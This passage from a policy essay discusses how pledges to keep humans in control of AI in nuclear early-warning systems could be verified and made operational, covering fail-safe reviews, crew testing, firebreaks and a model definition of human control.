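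Some observers want to move the negotiations outside the CCW. Governments did that with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and produced a treaty that the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty could come sooner and be stricter than one negotiated in the CCW, but it would probably not bind the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons.

Even a strong treaty might not cover the problem at Minab. People approved that target, so the strike did not involve an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. An AI-written nuclear threat assessment is not a weapon either. The Geneva talks and most of the nuclear pledges focus on the final act of using a weapon, so software that supplies the information beforehand can fall largely outside both.

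### Why verification is hard

Arms-control inspectors usually check things they can count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, give an example from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Because the warheads differed, inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

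Keeping a human in the loop produces no comparable signal. An inspector could watch an officer approve an alert without learning whether the officer had examined the evidence or whether the software could act without approval. A single setting may control whether approval is required, and staff could change it as soon as the inspector left.

Random visits would not help much. Suppose a country switches to automatic mode only during one ten-day crisis in ten years. A visit on a random day would have about a 0.3% chance of falling within the crisis. Monthly visits for ten years would raise the chance of at least one falling within it to about 28%, but only if the country still admitted foreign inspectors during a nuclear crisis, which it almost certainly would not.

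Governments also have a good military reason to refuse software inspections, because an adversary who studied a warning system's code might learn how to deceive it. Some governments may want an enemy to be unsure how quickly they would respond, as the Reagan administration did.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that interpretability research, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its output, cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. Perfect interpretability could show how a program arrived at a threat assessment, but not whether anyone at the command post had compared the assessment with the sensor readings.

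A promise that nobody can verify may still change how a country behaves. An engineer can cite it when rejecting an automatic mode for a new system, and a legislator can ask officials how they are keeping it. The promise will do less to reassure an adversary, who has to take it on trust.

### Making the pledges operational

Because it is difficult to verify what other countries do, the most practical proposals begin with what a government can check at home. One is a fail-safe review, in which independent experts periodically examine nuclear forces and related systems for ways they might cause accidental or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams argues that all nuclear-armed countries should extend these reviews to AI in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026. She points out that AI can influence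 how leaders interpret warnings even when it does not control a weapon.

A review of this kind could have been useful before June 1980. Someone tracing NORAD's messages from end to end might have asked what would happen if a chip changed one digit in the filler, and why NORAD had no display of what it was sending. They could have asked both questions without an enemy's cooperation. In a system that uses AI, reviewers could trace a threat assessment back to its data and ask, for each program along the way, what the president would see if that program were wrong.

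Williams also warns that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, and that these assumptions may no longer hold. The warning applies to the new reviews too, because their experts will still depend on tests. The experts can partly avoid the problem by assuming that the software will sometimes fail and examining whether the people around it would notice. They also need to repeat the review after every major change, since a review every few years could be out of date within months.

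Tests of AI-supported warning would supply some of the evidence. Su and colleagues argue that governments should back their principles with safety standards and reliability testing. A useful test would measure the crew and the software together. Half the crews would receive only sensor data, and the other half would also receive an AI-written assessment that was sometimes confidently wrong. Both groups would face false warnings and simulated attacks.

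Such a test needs many cases. If crews accept 5% of false warnings without the AI and 10% with it, researchers would need about 435 false warnings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 crews in each group and one false warning per crew each month, the test would take about nine months. A large military could do this, but only if engineers don't change the software during the test.

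In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes a formal commitment by the major nuclear powers, regular reports on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A software firebreak would have to recognise such an action, which may be as hard as recognising an attack. A physical separation, like the one between NORAD's test centre and its live system, is more dependable. Keeping AI programs off the equipment that transmits launch orders would be a similar precaution, but it would not stop a false assessment from persuading a president.

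Regular reports could address that risk without exposing any code. A government could list the steps between the sensor and the president that use AI, and say which of those steps require a person to approve the result. Other countries could not confirm the list, but they could compare it with later statements and ask about changes.

The lists would be easier to compare if governments agreed on what "human control" requires. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states start by identifying the features of AI systems that they find destabilising, and then work out what human oversight means for each function. For the assessment in the example, a definition might be:

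*No assessment that a nuclear attack is under way may reach the head of government until a named officer has compared it with data from at least one sensor that did not pass through the same software. If the officer cannot make the comparison in time, the assessment must state this at the top.*

Under this rule, the president in the example would receive either a checked assessment or a warning that nobody had checked it. The rule also avoids the words "meaningful", "critical" and "appropriate". Following it would take time during a fast submarine attack, and an enemy who read it would know which step to disrupt. A government could reduce the risk of disruption by publishing the rule without naming the sensors. It could do this, as resolution 80/23 urges, without waiting for every other nuclear power to agree.
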